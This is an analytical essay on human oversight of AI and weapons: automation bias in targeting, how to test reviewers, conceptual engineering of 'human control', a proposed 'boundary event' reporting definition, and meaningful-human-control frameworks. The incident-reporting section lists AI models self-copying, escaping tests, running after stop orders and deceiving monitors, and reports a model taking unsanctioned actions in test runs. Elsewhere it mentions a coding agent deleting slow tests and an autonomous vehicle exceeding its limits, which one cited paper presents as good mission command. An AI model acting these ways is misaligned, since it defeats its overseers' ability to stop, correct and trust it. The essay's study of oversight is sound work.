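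They also said that Lavender's list had included as many as 37,000 people and that the army knew the system was only 90% accurate. If both figures are right and describe the same list, about 3,700 people on it were not militants. Checking that the target is male would identify any women listed by mistake, but it would not identify any of the men.

The Israeli military denies this. The IDF (2024, updated October 2026) describes Lavender as a database that organises existing intelligence and says nobody may identify a target from it alone. Under its procedures, an analyst must assess the intelligence, a second officer must approve the target, and a commander decides on each strike. Kahn and colleagues, citing later press reporting, also think the account of decisions made in seconds was probably wrong. In their view, the use of Lavender reflected how much certainty commanders had chosen to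 require.

Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) found the two accounts "at least partially consonant". The officers described what they did, while the military mostly describes what its rules require, so a strict procedure and a 20-second review could both be real. Records of when each analyst opened and approved each file would largely resolve the disagreement, but neither account includes any.

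Admiral Brad Cooper, who led the American war against Iran in 2026, credited AI tools with cutting some processes from hours or days to seconds. He added that "Humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot", according to Chatham House's *The Iran war highlights the creeping use of AI in warfare* (2026). Defense One (2026) argued that an accidental strike on a girls' school showed targeting moving faster than people could validate it. The strike is weak evidence for that claim, which may still be right in general, because Chatham House reported in March that nobody had confirmed whether AI played any part. Oliverio's *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (2026) reports that witnesses at a congressional hearing in September also warned that human approval may not be enough to ensure control.

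A group's decision rate doesn't show how long each person has to decide. Vision of Humanity reports that a US exercise aimed for 1,000 tactical decisions an hour, or one every 3.6 seconds. But the exercise had earlier used 20 soldiers, and if 20 people shared those decisions equally, each would have 72 seconds per decision, which is still short but much longer than 3.6 seconds.

Review time is also only a proxy for whether the reviewer detects errors. A reviewer can't read an intelligence file in 20 seconds, so a very short time is good evidence that review failed. A long time is much weaker evidence that it worked, because someone can look at a misleading summary for ten minutes and still approve it.

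### Can better conditions fix it?

Defenders of human review reply that these results come from bad working conditions, which employers can change. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) supports their explanation of the results. It treats monitoring as a signal detection task and lists factors that impair it, including poor interfaces, too little time, and gaps in attention, motivation and training. The evidence that changing these factors improves monitoring is more mixed.

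The cadets' results are the best evidence for training. Michael Horowitz, one of the researchers, told Defense One (2026) that the study suggests training against automation bias could work, but that cadets' training is "probably not representative of the average military right now". The researchers can't show that training caused the difference between the cadets and the public, because the public took the test three years earlier and the two groups differed in other ways.

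In a less encouraging medical trial, described by NEJM Clinician, 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI worked through six invented cases with ChatGPT's suggestions available. The researchers planted serious errors in the suggestions given to one group, and those physicians scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning than the group given error-free advice. Some drop was almost inevitable, because they would have had to catch practically every error to match the other group. Still, the course clearly didn't fully protect them from bad advice. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends practising on cases where the AI is known to be wrong, which might help more.

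In an experiment with 2,784 people that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites, participants corrected fewer of the AI's mistakes when a correction took extra work. Reviewers are therefore likely to override less often in an office where approving takes one click and overriding requires a form.

Designers can also make people commit to their own answer before they see the AI's. This reduces over-reliance, but people prefer and trust designs that don't require it, according to *Cybernetic and Epistemic* (2026). A company that picks its interface by user satisfaction would probably pick one that leads to more over-reliance. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) found a similar problem with a new display for checking an AI agent's work. Users spotted errors faster and felt more confident, but were not meaningfully more accurate.

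Giving reviewers less to do may not help either. Yan's standing rules cut the average number of prompts from 18 to 10.9, and people blocked less overreach. The designs differed in several ways, so fewer prompts may not explain the drop in blocking.

Employers can also influence whether reviewers override a system. Each override makes an hourly quota harder to meet, so *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends that reviewers face no career penalty for overriding. The professionals in the Joint Research Centre study put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness when the two conflicted, and asked for better guidance on when to override.

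Reviewers may get worse even under good conditions, because people lose skills they no longer use. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) describes this as "Oversight degrades the overseer". A radiologist who has confirmed an AI's readings for five years may be worse at catching its errors than one who started last month, even with the same screen and training. Human review can still work, but an employer has to measure its quality rather than infer it from good conditions.

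### What an oversight test must contain

Researchers writing in The Parliament Magazine have called for the EU's AI Act to make tests of human oversight mandatory. A valid test needs seeded errors (known mistakes that a tester plants among the system's outputs), and these should resemble the system's real errors. A reviewer can easily spot that a loan recommendation is missing the applicant's name, but may still miss a plausible recommendation based on the wrong income. A company that chooses the errors for its own test has a reason to choose easy ones.

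How often the errors appear matters almost as much. Kahn and colleagues cite a review which found that people make more automation bias errors when the system is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies. A test with errors in 30% of cases would put reviewers on alert and overstate how well they catch errors in normal work. Testing at the real error rate takes longer, but a tester can spread the planted cases over weeks of normal work without announcing which ones are fake. Someone has to remove each planted case before it affects a real applicant. For weapons, the test would have to take place in exercises.

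The test should also match reviewers' normal working conditions, with the same number of cases per hour, the same screens and the same pressure from managers. If a bank's loan officers catch 80% of planted errors in a quiet training room with five minutes per case, the bank still knows little about how many they catch in their normal work with one minute per case.

Finally, the test needs a stated minimum detection rate, which a regulator can derive from the harm it will tolerate. Suppose a system is wrong in 5% of cases and the regulator will accept missed errors in 2% of cases. Reviewers must then catch at least 60% of the errors, because 5% × (1 − 0.6) = 2%. The test also needs a maximum rate of needless overrides, since a reviewer who overrides everything catches every error. If reviewers may override at most 1% of the system's correct decisions, at most 2% + 0.95%, or about 3%, of decisions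 would be wrong after review. Reviewers A and B would both fail under these limits.

The rule should also specify how to account for chance. With 50 planted errors, reviewers whose true catch rate is 60% would score below 60% about 44% of the time. If the regulator wants 95% confidence that the true rate is at least 60%, reviewers would need to catch about 38 of the 50.

Some systems would fail no matter who reviewed them. In Singapore's air defence case, the detection rate might be close to zero even with the best-trained crew, so any real control would have to come from what people decide beforehand.

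## Conceptual engineering and how it applies to policy terms

In air defence, people exercise most of their control before an attack, when they decide where a system may fire and at what. A policy drafter could therefore argue that "human control" should mean this earlier planning, even if many people take it to mean a person pressing the button to fire. This proposal is about what the term ought to mean, so a dictionary can't settle whether it is right. Philosophers call this kind of work conceptual engineering. It involves assessing existing concepts and repairing or replacing them for a stated purpose.

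### Carnap's recipe for replacing a concept

The philosopher Rudolf Carnap's method of explication replaces an inexact concept with a more exact one that can serve the same purpose within a theory. His standard example was "fish". The everyday concept suited fishmongers and included whales. Biologists replaced it with a concept Carnap labelled "piscis", roughly a cold-blooded vertebrate that lives in water, which excludes whales.

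Brun (2015) explains in *Explication as a Method of Conceptual Re-engineering* that Carnap judged a replacement concept by four criteria. It must be similar enough to the old concept to take its place where that matters, and it must be more exact. It should also be fruitful, which for Carnap meant that people can use it to state many general laws. The fourth criterion, simplicity, mostly breaks ties. A replacement can do well on one criterion and badly on another, so biologists could stop counting whales as fish, giving up some similarity to the old concept for a more fruitful one. Brun adds that an ambiguous or contradictory replacement is ruled out, however well it does on the other criteria.

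Brun's example of mineral hardness is closer to what a drafter needs. "Hard" can mean resistant to scratching, bending or breaking, so a mineralogist first picks scratching. The mineralogist then writes down what any replacement term must get right. For example, diamond has to come out harder than most minerals, and two stones can't each be harder than the other. Only after that, the mineralogist defines one mineral as harder than another if it scratches the other and leaves a visible mark. This test covers every mineral and is easy to use, though it is imperfect because some minerals resist scratching better on one face than on another.

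A drafter who followed this order would decide whether "control" means control over a weapon or control over its effects before arguing about thresholds. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Rudolf Carnap*, a concept needs explication only if it isn't clear or exact enough for the purpose at hand, so some loose terms can stay as they are.

Treaties differ from scientific theories, and Brun distinguishes explication from changes for purely practical reasons. Similarity, exactness and simplicity carry over to law fairly easily, but fruitfulness needs adapting. A legal term is probably fruitful if people can use it in many decisions. For example, "seconds from command to stop" is useful to the ministry buying a weapon, the tester and the investigator examining an accident.

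### Asking what the concept is for

In *Gender and Race* (2000), the philosopher Sally Haslanger distinguishes three ways to ask what something is. People can study the concept they already have, investigate what their words actually refer to, or ask what the concept is for and whether another would serve that purpose better. Haslanger later called the third approach "ameliorative".

Haslanger wanted concepts of gender and race that would help fight injustice. Her account defines gender by social position, with women as the group that society subordinates. A woman whom nobody subordinated would apparently not count as a woman. In such cases Haslanger puts the concept's purpose ahead of ordinary usage, but she doesn't present her definition as the only acceptable one.

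How much human control a rule should require depends on whether the rule exists to spare civilians, to hold someone accountable for each death, or to keep machines from deciding whom to kill. A survey of officers could show what they mean by "human control", and a study of weapons in service could show how much control armies exercise, but neither could show how much they should exercise. The purposes can also conflict. An automatic missile defence might protect civilians better than any human gunner could, even though no person decides on each shot.

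In *Design for values and conceptual engineering*, Veluwenkamp and van den Hoven (2023) turn the idea into a procedure for engineers. Design for values is a method that derives norms from a moral value, such as responsibility, and then derives technical requirements from those norms. If one of the norms is that people must have control, the requirements depend on what "control" means.

Veluwenkamp and van den Hoven compare two conceptions of control in a simplified example about autonomous weapons. On the conception they draw from the philosopher Robert Sparrow, people control an outcome only if they can causally influence it. Johannes Himmelreich proposed instead that the outcome must happen if a person orders it, and not otherwise, "in all relevantly similar situations". Veluwenkamp and van den Hoven conclude that arguably nobody can be responsible for what an autonomous weapon does on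 Sparrow's conception, while somebody can on Himmelreich's.

Both conceptions would be hard to test. Veluwenkamp and van den Hoven's causal rule covers anyone who "is (or has been) able to causally influence" the outcome, which plainly includes the crew that launches the radar-hunting munition. The rule excludes the munition only if the influence must be direct, but the word "direct" appears in their discussion and not in the rule.

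With Himmelreich's conception, the verdict depends on how the tester describes the outcome. Suppose the search area contains six radars, one of them beside a school. In 96 of 100 trials, the launch order leads to a strike on one radar, and each radar is hit equally often. The outcome "a radar is hit" then follows the order in 96 trials, but "the radar beside the school is hit" follows it in only 16 of the same 100 trials.

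To choose between conceptions, Veluwenkamp and van den Hoven ask what function the concept has now and whether it should have that function. They then keep an existing conception, borrow one from another field or build a new one, depending on which performs the function best. Himmelreich and Sebastian Köhler take a similar approach to the "responsibility gap", the worry that nobody is responsible when an AI system causes harm. They treat it as partly a dispute about what "responsibility" means, and would settle it by asking why responsibility matters. If responsibility matters because victims need compensation, compulsory insurance might close much of the gap, but insurance would do little for people who want someone to blame.

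Some concepts may have too many functions to be engineered. The philosopher Ibo van de Poel argues in *The distinction between generic and specific concepts and why it matters* that generic concepts have no well-delineated function, which makes designing them problematic, while specific concepts can be designed. "Human control" looks generic by that standard, since governments want it to serve several functions at once.

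### Arguing over a word to decide what to do

Two cooks agree about how a chili tastes, but one says it is spicy and the other says it isn't. Plunkett and Sundell (2013) think the cooks are negotiating what should count as "spicy", because once everyone in the kitchen calls the dish spicy, nobody will add more spice. The paper calls this a metalinguistic negotiation, a dispute in which people use a word in conflicting ways to put forward views about how it should be used. Each speaker can say something true, in their own sense of the word, and still disagree with the other about something that matters.

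Their example of torture has higher stakes. One speaker says that waterboarding is torture, following the United Nations definition, which covers severe physical or mental suffering inflicted to obtain information or punish. Another denies it, following the US Justice Department's former practice of reserving the word for pain at the level of death, organ failure or permanent impairment of a significant body function. The two may agree on everything that happens during waterboarding, but in a debate about prisoners the choice of definition affects what interrogators are allowed to do.

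Suppose a delegate whose government wants a treaty says the radar-hunting munition is not under human control, and a delegate whose government opposes one says it is. Both know that the crew chose the type of radar and the search area, and that nobody looks at the radar before the munition strikes. The treaty supporter uses "human control" to mean that a person judges each target, and the opponent uses it to mean that people set the weapon's limits. More trials of the munition wouldn't settle this, because the delegates disagree about what the term should mean. They do so because a rule requiring human control would ban the munition under the supporter's definition and allow it under the opponent's.

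It would help to ask both delegates to restate their positions without the word "control". The treaty supporter might say that a person should look at each radar before the weapon hits it. The opponent might say it is enough for people to choose the type of target and the area. They would still disagree, but about a design requirement that an engineer can cost and a tester can check.

The delegates may refuse, and that could be rational. Plunkett and Sundell explain that a familiar word has associations that a paraphrase lacks, so a speaker who gives up the word loses some ability to persuade. Campaigners have spent more than ten years building support for "human control", and few governments would want to tell voters that they oppose it. Plunkett and Sundell (2023), in *Varieties of Metalinguistic Negotiation*, add that speakers need not be sincere or trying to persuade the people they are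 talking to. Türkiye's statement for the record fits this description, since its main audience was probably whoever interprets the report later.

This reading may miss what divides the two governments. Teresa Marques, in *What Metalinguistic Negotiations Can't Do*, argues that such negotiations are neither necessary nor sufficient for a genuine dispute about values. Two governments could mean the same thing by "human control" and disagree only about whether outsiders may judge them. One way to test for this would be to offer the opposing government a binding treaty that uses its own definition. If it still refused, better wording probably wouldn't help. Russia might well refuse, since it wants each state to choose its own methods of control.

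### Whether a new definition changes the subject

The Oxford philosopher P. F. Strawson objected that replacing an everyday concept with a scientific one changes the subject, so it doesn't solve a philosophical problem about the everyday concept. He compared this to giving a physiology textbook to someone who says, with a sigh, that they wish they understood the human heart.

A ministry could do the same thing by defining human control as the ability to stop a weapon within two seconds, and then announcing that all its weapons are under human control. A voter who wanted a person to decide who dies would still not know whether a person does.

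Brun accepts Strawson's objection when people want to understand the old concept itself. When they want a tool, Brun proposes stating in advance which uses the replacement must preserve. Botanists count bananas and aubergines as berries but exclude strawberries. This classification is useful in botany but would be absurd in a cookbook. For the ministry, one such condition could be that a weapon does not count as under human control if its operator has no information about the target, which the two-second definition would not meet.

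Haslanger sets two conditions for giving an ordinary word a new meaning. The word should keep its central functions, and the change should be politically acceptable, which depends on the goals it serves and its effects. If the main function of "human control" is to make sure somebody can answer for an attack, the ministry's definition also fails the first condition.

The ministry could avoid the problem by calling its measure "stop time" instead of "human control". Announcing that every weapon has a stop time under two seconds would mislead nobody. But the ministry would also get less credit for it, which gives us reason to expect ministries to prefer "human control".

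### How far a law can fix what a word means

In *Conceptual Engineering, Topics, Metasemantics, and Lack of Control*, the philosopher Herman Cappelen defends a more radical objection against its critics. He thinks people mostly can't control what their words mean, and that the processes that change meanings are too obscure to steer. When astronomers voted in 2006 for a definition of "planet" that excluded Pluto, the vote alone did not change the word's meaning, and if "planet" now means what they voted for, that is partly luck.

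One reply is that many repairs don't need to change a whole language. Plunkett and Sundell mention a couple who agree on what "walkable" will mean while they look for a house. They also note that other philosophers think institutions can make larger changes, as when the World Health Organization classifies diseases.

Legislators have more power over what words mean than astronomers do, because a statute can define a term for its own purposes, and the legal duty follows that definition whether or not the public adopts it. California's law, for example, requires developers to report a loss of control only if someone is killed or injured, although few people would define the phrase that way. Cappelen's objection therefore applies much less strongly to a statute than to a philosopher's proposal.

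A defined term still leaves room for interpretation, because its definition is made of other words that people also have to interpret. California's definition uses "loss of control" without explaining it. An engineer and a lawyer can read "traceable" in the same rule and keep different records. In a treaty, each government usually applies the definition to its own weapons first, and there may be no court to correct its interpretation.

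Judges can also rely on a term's ordinary meaning even when a statute defines it differently. An American statute that implements the Chemical Weapons Convention defined "chemical weapon" so broadly that it covered almost any harmful use of a toxic chemical. Prosecutors used it against Carol Anne Bond, who had put chemicals on the car door, mailbox and doorknob of a woman having an affair with her husband. In *Bond v. United States* (2014), the Supreme Court refused to read the statute that broadly, partly because nobody would ordinarily call this a chemical weapon. If a law defined "human control" as a timer and a programmed boundary, a court might similarly decide that control has to involve a person. Whether or not that improved the law, the term would no longer mean what the drafters intended. An unfamiliar label such as "stop time" has less ordinary meaning for a judge to rely on.

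### Whether the dispute can ever end

In 1956 the philosopher W. B. Gallie argued that some concepts, such as art and democracy, are essentially contested, meaning that people who use them properly will always disagree about their proper use. If "human control" is one of them, no definition can end the dispute over its use.

"Human control" meets several of Gallie's conditions for an essentially contested concept. It is a term of approval, and control has several parts that people rank differently. Israel, for example, emphasises planning, while Ireland wants people to be able to act on their judgement throughout an operation. New weapons keep changing what might count as control, and each side knows that others reject its use of the term.

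Two of Gallie's other conditions fit less well. One is that the rival users all look back to an example whose authority they accept. The best candidate is perhaps a soldier who sees an enemy and decides to fire, but a country that depends on automatic air defence may not accept that as its model. The other is that the competition plausibly sustains or develops what all the users admire. Between 2024 and 2026, the competition over "human control" mostly removed measures from the text.

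Even if "human control" is essentially contested, governments can agree on tests without agreeing on the concept. People have argued about democracy for centuries, yet electoral law still sets a voting age and rules for counting ballots. A treaty could likewise limit how long a munition may search while its parties still disagree about whether the limit amounts to human control. Gallie's argument is a decent reason not to attempt one final definition, but it does little to justify refusing a time limit. Governments that want to avoid being tested have an interest in treating it as a reason for both.

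### Five steps for repairing "loss of control"

A term is easier to repair when it serves only one purpose, as "loss of control" nearly does in a law on reporting AI incidents. The repair below is hypothetical, though several of its cases resemble events at Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute.

The drafter begins by stating the term's purpose, which here is to warn a regulator, before anyone is harmed, about events that could lead to a disaster. Other purposes, such as punishing developers or compensating victims, would probably need different terms.

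The next step is to list the cases the term must settle and the verdict the drafter wants in each. The list should come before any proposed definition, because people who already have a definition are tempted to choose cases it handles well. Ideally, someone who isn't writing the definition would choose the cases.

The drafter then proposes a replacement with a new name, "boundary event". This occurs when a model enters or alters a computer system, unless both the system's owner and the model's developer have allowed it. It also occurs when any copy of the model is still running 60 seconds after an authorised person orders it to stop. The table compares this definition with California's wording, on the assumption that only the last case involves an injury.

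| Case | Should the developer report it? | California's "loss of control" | "Boundary event" |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model copies itself to a rented server and runs there for a month | Yes | No | Yes |
| A model gets out of a test and into a real company's system | Yes | No | Yes |
| Testers give a model internet access, and it tampers with an outsider's system | Yes | No | Yes |
| Staff order a model to stop, and it runs for another hour | Yes | No | Yes |
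| A model runs a power grid well; nobody could switch it off, but nobody has tried | Yes | No | No |
| A criminal tells a model to break into a bank, and it does | No, a separate duty covers misuse | No | Yes |
| A model gives bad medical advice that injures a patient | No | Probably not | No |

The fourth step is to score the replacement on Carnap's criteria. On similarity, it gives the wanted result in five of the seven cases, compared with two for California's wording. The drafter could remove the false alarm about the bank robbery by exempting anything a user asked for. But the testers in Anthropic's incidents had asked their models to break into a target, so the exemption might exclude those incidents too. An unnecessary report about a bank robbery seems better than risking that.

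The replacement is also fairly exact. Two engineers with the same logs should agree on whether the 60-second criterion was met, and usually on whether a model entered a private system. They might disagree about a public website whose terms forbid automated visitors. If reading such a page counts as entering without permission, a popular model could cause thousands of boundary events a day, so the drafter would have to decide whether it counts.

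The replacement is fruitful because a regulator could use it to calculate rates and compare models. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in 9 of 43 runs of the UK institute's test. If each of those nine runs included a boundary event, the rate was 21%, which could serve as a baseline for the next model. The replacement is also reasonably simple, although anyone deciding whether a model was allowed into a system has to check two permissions.

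The last step is to check what the new definition leaves out. It misses the power grid model because it covers only events, and the loss of an ability may not show up as an event until people need that ability. Requiring developers to order a stop every month would catch some of these cases. The definition also misses a model that deceives its monitors while staying within the systems it is allowed to use, and one that persuades an engineer to give it wider access.

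For these reasons, the law should keep "loss of control" for the risks that developers must assess, as the EU's Code of Practice does, and use "boundary event" only for what they must report. Otherwise, a company that went a year without a boundary event could announce that its models were under control, even if nobody there had ever ordered one to stop.

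## Proposed definitions of meaningful human control compared

Several research groups have tried to define what makes human control meaningful, although the term has to serve more than one purpose. Testing each definition would require quite different evidence, from a person's understanding of a system to the system's log records.

### Tracking and tracing

In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) proposed two necessary conditions for such control, which they call tracking and tracing. They adapted both from the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, who hold that people are responsible for an action if the process behind it responds to reasons and is their own. For example, people with agoraphobia may see that they ought to go outside and help someone but be unable to do it, because their decision process doesn't respond well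 enough to that reason.

Tracking requires a system to be "demonstrably and verifiably" responsive to the human moral reasons that matter in the circumstances. The system must be one that would behave differently if the relevant facts or reasons were different, so a correct result isn't enough. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the example of software that told photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies by looking for snow in the background. It did well at first, but mistook a husky in the snow for a wolf.

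Tracing requires that at least one person who designs or uses the system can understand what it does and what effects it may have. That person must also understand that others may legitimately hold them responsible for those effects.

*Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* (Kozlovski, 2025) retells a case in which Lucy wants to drive her automated car herself, and the car lets her. A few minutes later she fails to slow down for an obstruction, so the car takes back control. The car tracked her wish to drive until that wish conflicted with safety, which was a more important reason. Tracing also requires a person who both knows when the car will step in and accepts responsibility for how it behaves. If Lucy assumes the car will catch all her mistakes, and its engineers assume she will catch all of the car's, there may be nobody who meets this condition when the car crashes.

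Suppose a commander sends an autonomous drone to attack a building but would call off the attack if children were inside. The drone tracks this reason if it holds fire when children are there and attacks when they aren't. Tracing can fail even if everyone involved means well. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe programmers who know a weapon's limits but leave responsibility for its use to commanders, and commanders who accept that responsibility but overestimate the weapon.

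Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven also count a weapon as under meaningful human control when a commander knows that it can't comply with the law of armed conflict and uses it for an unlawful attack anyway. They accept that control doesn't make a system good. Even if the attack is a war crime, the weapon meets both conditions, because it responds to the commander's (bad) reasons and the commander is clearly to blame.

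### What a tester would do with the two conditions

A tester could check tracking with pairs of scenarios. In some pairs the only difference is a fact that should change the drone's behaviour, such as children in the building. In the others it is a fact that shouldn't, such as clouds. Let a be the share of the first kind of pair in which the behaviour changes as it should, and b the share of the second kind in which it stays the same. A simple score is

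T = a + b − 1

A perfect system scores 1. A system that ignores everything scores 0, and one that chooses at random whether to change its behaviour scores 0 on average. A drone that responds correctly in 90 of 100 relevant pairs but changes its behaviour in 30 of 100 irrelevant ones scores 0.9 + 0.7 − 1 = 0.6.

Before running the trials, the tester has to decide whose reasons count. The definition requires only that the reasons be human, so they could belong to the driver, the designer or the legislature. A driver who is late may want to break the speed limit, and a car that keeps to the limit tracks the legislature's reasons but not the driver's. A system can also track a person's immediate reasons but not their longer-term ones, as *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) points out. For example, a coding agent told to speed up a program's tests might delete the slow ones, even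 though its user wants reliable software.

Kozlovski points out that reasons don't always favour one action. A patient may have to choose between an operation that prolongs life but causes severe pain and a shorter life without pain. Perhaps neither option is better, yet they aren't equally good. The tester then has no correct answer to mark the system against. Kozlovski examines three proposals for choosing which reasons a system should track and finds that none handles such cases adequately. A tester could list every acceptable action and fail the system only if it does something else, but the test would then be easiest to pass in these hard cases, because more than one action would be acceptable.

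Tracing is awkward to score because one person has to meet both parts. If u is a person's understanding of the system and r is how far that person accepts responsibility, both from 0 to 1, the score for the whole chain of people is

max over people of min(u, r)

Suppose a programmer scores 0.9 for understanding and 0.1 for responsibility, while a commander scores 0.2 and 1. The programmer's lower score is 0.1 and the commander's is 0.2, so the chain scores 0.2, the higher of the two. A tester who took the best score on each part from either person would get 0.9 and 1, and miss that neither person scores high on both.

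The tester could measure u by scoring people's forecasts of the system's behaviour, as in a test of predictability, but someone would have to set the pass mark. Kozlovski notes that the framework is deliberately vague about whether a person needs to know how the system usually behaves or how it works inside. Measuring r is harder, because a signed form shows little more than that someone accepted responsibility on paper.

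### The four properties and their measurement

Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2021), in *Meaningful human control*, derived four properties from tracking and tracing to give engineers something they could design for. The "moral operational design domain" in the first property is the set of situations in which a system both can and ought to operate. A hammer can injure someone, but that use is outside its moral domain.

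| Property | What a tester could check | What a later driving study asked |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The system has an explicit moral operational design domain and stays inside it | Whether a written domain exists, and how often the system leaves it | Nothing |
| 2. People and the AI have compatible pictures of each other and of the situation | Whether each can predict what the other will do | Whether the car understood the driver, the driver understood the car, and they worked together |
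| 3. People have the ability and authority to control the system | Whether they can intervene in the time available | Whether the driver felt in sufficient control |
| 4. The AI's actions have explicit links to people who know they are responsible | Whether records lead from an outcome to a decision and a name | Whether the driver felt responsible |

The third property comes with a useful rule, which is that nobody's responsibility should exceed their authority, and nobody's authority should exceed their ability. A tester could apply it with three lists of tasks:

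tasks a person answers for ⊆ tasks they may perform ⊆ tasks they can perform in time

A driver who is responsible for collisions and is allowed to brake still lacks meaningful control if the car gives three seconds' warning and the driver needs seven to understand the situation. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues would take a similar view of a manager who has the final say on hiring but only signs off on the software's recommendations.

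The paper argues that a system that completely lacks any one of the four properties is not under meaningful human control, but that a system with all four might not be either. Each property is a matter of degree, and the paper sets no thresholds. It also says the boundary of the moral domain will probably remain unclear, because people disagree about morals. A tester could therefore rank two designs of the same car but couldn't say whether either passes.

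*Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (George, Suryana and colleagues, 2026) is the driving study in the table. It put 24 drivers in a virtual reality simulator. In each of eight automated drives, the software steered towards a motorcycle without warning, and the car would hit it unless the driver intervened. In half the drives, driver and software steered together. In the others, control passed entirely to the driver once they applied enough force to the wheel. After each drive, the drivers rated statements from 1 to 10. None of the statements covered the first property, because the moral domain was the same in both modes.

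The researchers had predicted 15 links between these ratings and how people drove, and they confirmed one. The more a driver and the software steered against each other, the less the driver felt that the car understood them. This result remains statistically significant after a correction for 15 tests. Contrary to another prediction, drivers reported more control in drives where they had reacted more slowly. The study had only 24 participants, all young people from one university community, so it could easily have missed real links. George and colleagues present it as a trial of their method.

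A bigger problem for testers is that the car followed a path the researchers had recorded in advance, so it couldn't understand anyone's intentions. The ratings for "understood my intentions" instead measured how well the steering happened to suit the driver. A manufacturer could raise this score by making the wheel feel softer, without making the car respond to any more of the driver's reasons.

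The same study contains a real example of how raw agreement can mislead. Two researchers read the drivers' written comments and coded 57 factors as present or absent. They agreed on 38, or 67%, but Cohen's kappa was about −0.2. Each had marked most factors as present, so chance alone would have produced 72% agreement. They never agreed that a factor was absent. After discussion they settled on 47 factors.

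*Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems* treats tracking as a matter of degree. *A Meaningful Human Control Perspective on User Perception* (2024) describes work that divides reasons into four levels: moral (obeying traffic rules), strategic (getting home), tactical (overtaking) and operational (steering). It also mentions a quantitative formulation for vehicle control based on that work. A tester should probably report the four levels separately, because if each counted equally, a car that ran a series of red lights could still score three out of four by satisfying the strategic, tactical and operational reasons.

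Tracing has had less attention. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues point to work that uses information theory to measure how much a person causally contributed to an outcome, though they warn that it makes simplifying assumptions. Such a measure also wouldn't show whether the person understood the system.

### Limits on use

Military planners exercise much of their control before a weapon acts. *Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams* (van Diggelen, van den Bosch and colleagues, 2023) calls this prior control and contrasts it with real-time control. Prior control gives people more time to think than real-time control does, but they know less about the situation in which the weapon will act.

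Van Diggelen and colleagues' definition requires people to make every moral decision, though a machine may carry out a decision that people have already made, as a guided torpedo does. The definition is harder to apply to a naval mine that recognises the sound of a ship, or an uncrewed vessel that attacks whatever it classifies as a threat. They accept that the boundary depends on expert judgement, so two experts may well disagree about the uncrewed vessel.

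The ICRC avoids much of this difficulty by asking for limits on a weapon's targets, duration, area and scale, similar to those in the UN drafts. If we treat these limits as a definition, people control a weapon when they have confined it tightly enough to judge its effects in advance. Limiting duration also limits how outdated the planners' information can become.

An inspector can check these limits against the weapon's log and software settings. A commander's understanding leaves much less evidence, so the inspector would have to rely mainly on what the commander says afterwards, when admitting ignorance might lead to prosecution. A commander who understood the weapon during training may also have forgotten much about it a year later.

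Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven cite six things that the former war crimes prosecutor Dan Saxon thinks a general must consider before deploying such a weapon, including whether the enemy could tamper with its software. To verify the general's understanding, an inspector would need to know whether the general had considered each of the six and judged it correctly.

Limits on area and time also have a direct connection to harm. Suppose a weapon meets objects that it would wrongly attack at an average rate of λ per square kilometre per hour. Over an area A and a time t, the chance that it meets at least one is

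1 − e^(−λAt)

With an invented λ of 0.001, the radar-hunting munition that searches a 20-kilometre square for two hours has a 55% chance of meeting such an object, if nothing ends its flight sooner. If it searches one square kilometre for five minutes, the chance is about 1 in 12,000. An inspector can verify A and t exactly. But λ might be a hundred times higher over a town than over a desert, and estimating it still takes a person who understands both the weapon and the place. Without that estimate, compliance with the limits on A and t is only weak evidence that the attack is safe.

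*Human-controllable AI* (Liu and Xu, 2025) adds two requirements that are similarly easy to inspect, although it doesn't set a pass mark for either. First, human overrides must take effect. If a doctor rejects an AI diagnosis, the system must let the doctor change it and then use the changed version. A tester could enter 300 corrections and count how many reach the patient's record. Checking only for an override button could miss this failure, because the software might accept a correction and then overwrite it. Second, the system must log the input data, the software version and any human intervention for each decision. This log would supply much of the evidence for the fourth property above.

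### Command instead of control

*Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) proposes that armed forces replace meaningful human control with "meaningful human command". The proposal builds on mission command, a leadership philosophy in many Western armies. The commander explains what a mission must achieve and why, sets limits, and leaves subordinates to work out how. Under the proposal, some of these subordinates would be machines. Devitt (2023) had earlier used "meaningful human command" for instructions that people give a weapon in advance, modelled on the directives patients write about their future medical care.

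One of their reasons is that an enemy will jam radio links, so a weapon that needs constant supervision is easy to disable. Another is that armies want autonomous systems for their speed, which human supervision takes away. They also see a basic conflict between control and autonomy, even within human teams, because a subordinate controlled at every step has no room for initiative.

These are good objections to constant supervision, which the 2018 definition doesn't require. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say explicitly that a person can be in control without being close to the action in space or time. The two papers disagree more clearly about responsibility. Hepworth and colleagues argue that a chain of human decisions always leads to a weapon's deployment, so a chain of responsibility always exists. The tracing condition requires at least one person in that chain to both understand the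 weapon and accept responsibility for it, and there might be no such person.

Their fictional example shows what the new term would change. A commander sends a wounded soldier to hospital in an autonomous vehicle. The vehicle offers three routes that balance the soldier's need for surgery against the risk of detection in different ways. This is a fairly good example of Kozlovski's problem of reasons that don't settle a choice. The commander picks the middle option and tells the vehicle to send a notification and a recommendation if a detour would add more than 5% to the journey time.

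A fallen tree then blocks the track, and the way round would add 7%. The vehicle reports this, but the message doesn't get through, so it takes the detour without approval. The commander approves when the news arrives, but the vehicle is already on its way. Hepworth and colleagues say the vehicle exceeded its limits but present this as good mission command, since a human driver would have done the same.

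The order is easier to test than "meaningful" because it contains a number and the vehicle can log its estimate of the extra time. But two assessors could still disagree about whether the vehicle broke the order. Read literally, the order required the vehicle to notify the commander, which it tried to do. The paper instead treats 5% as a limit on what the vehicle may do without permission, and under that reading the vehicle broke the order.

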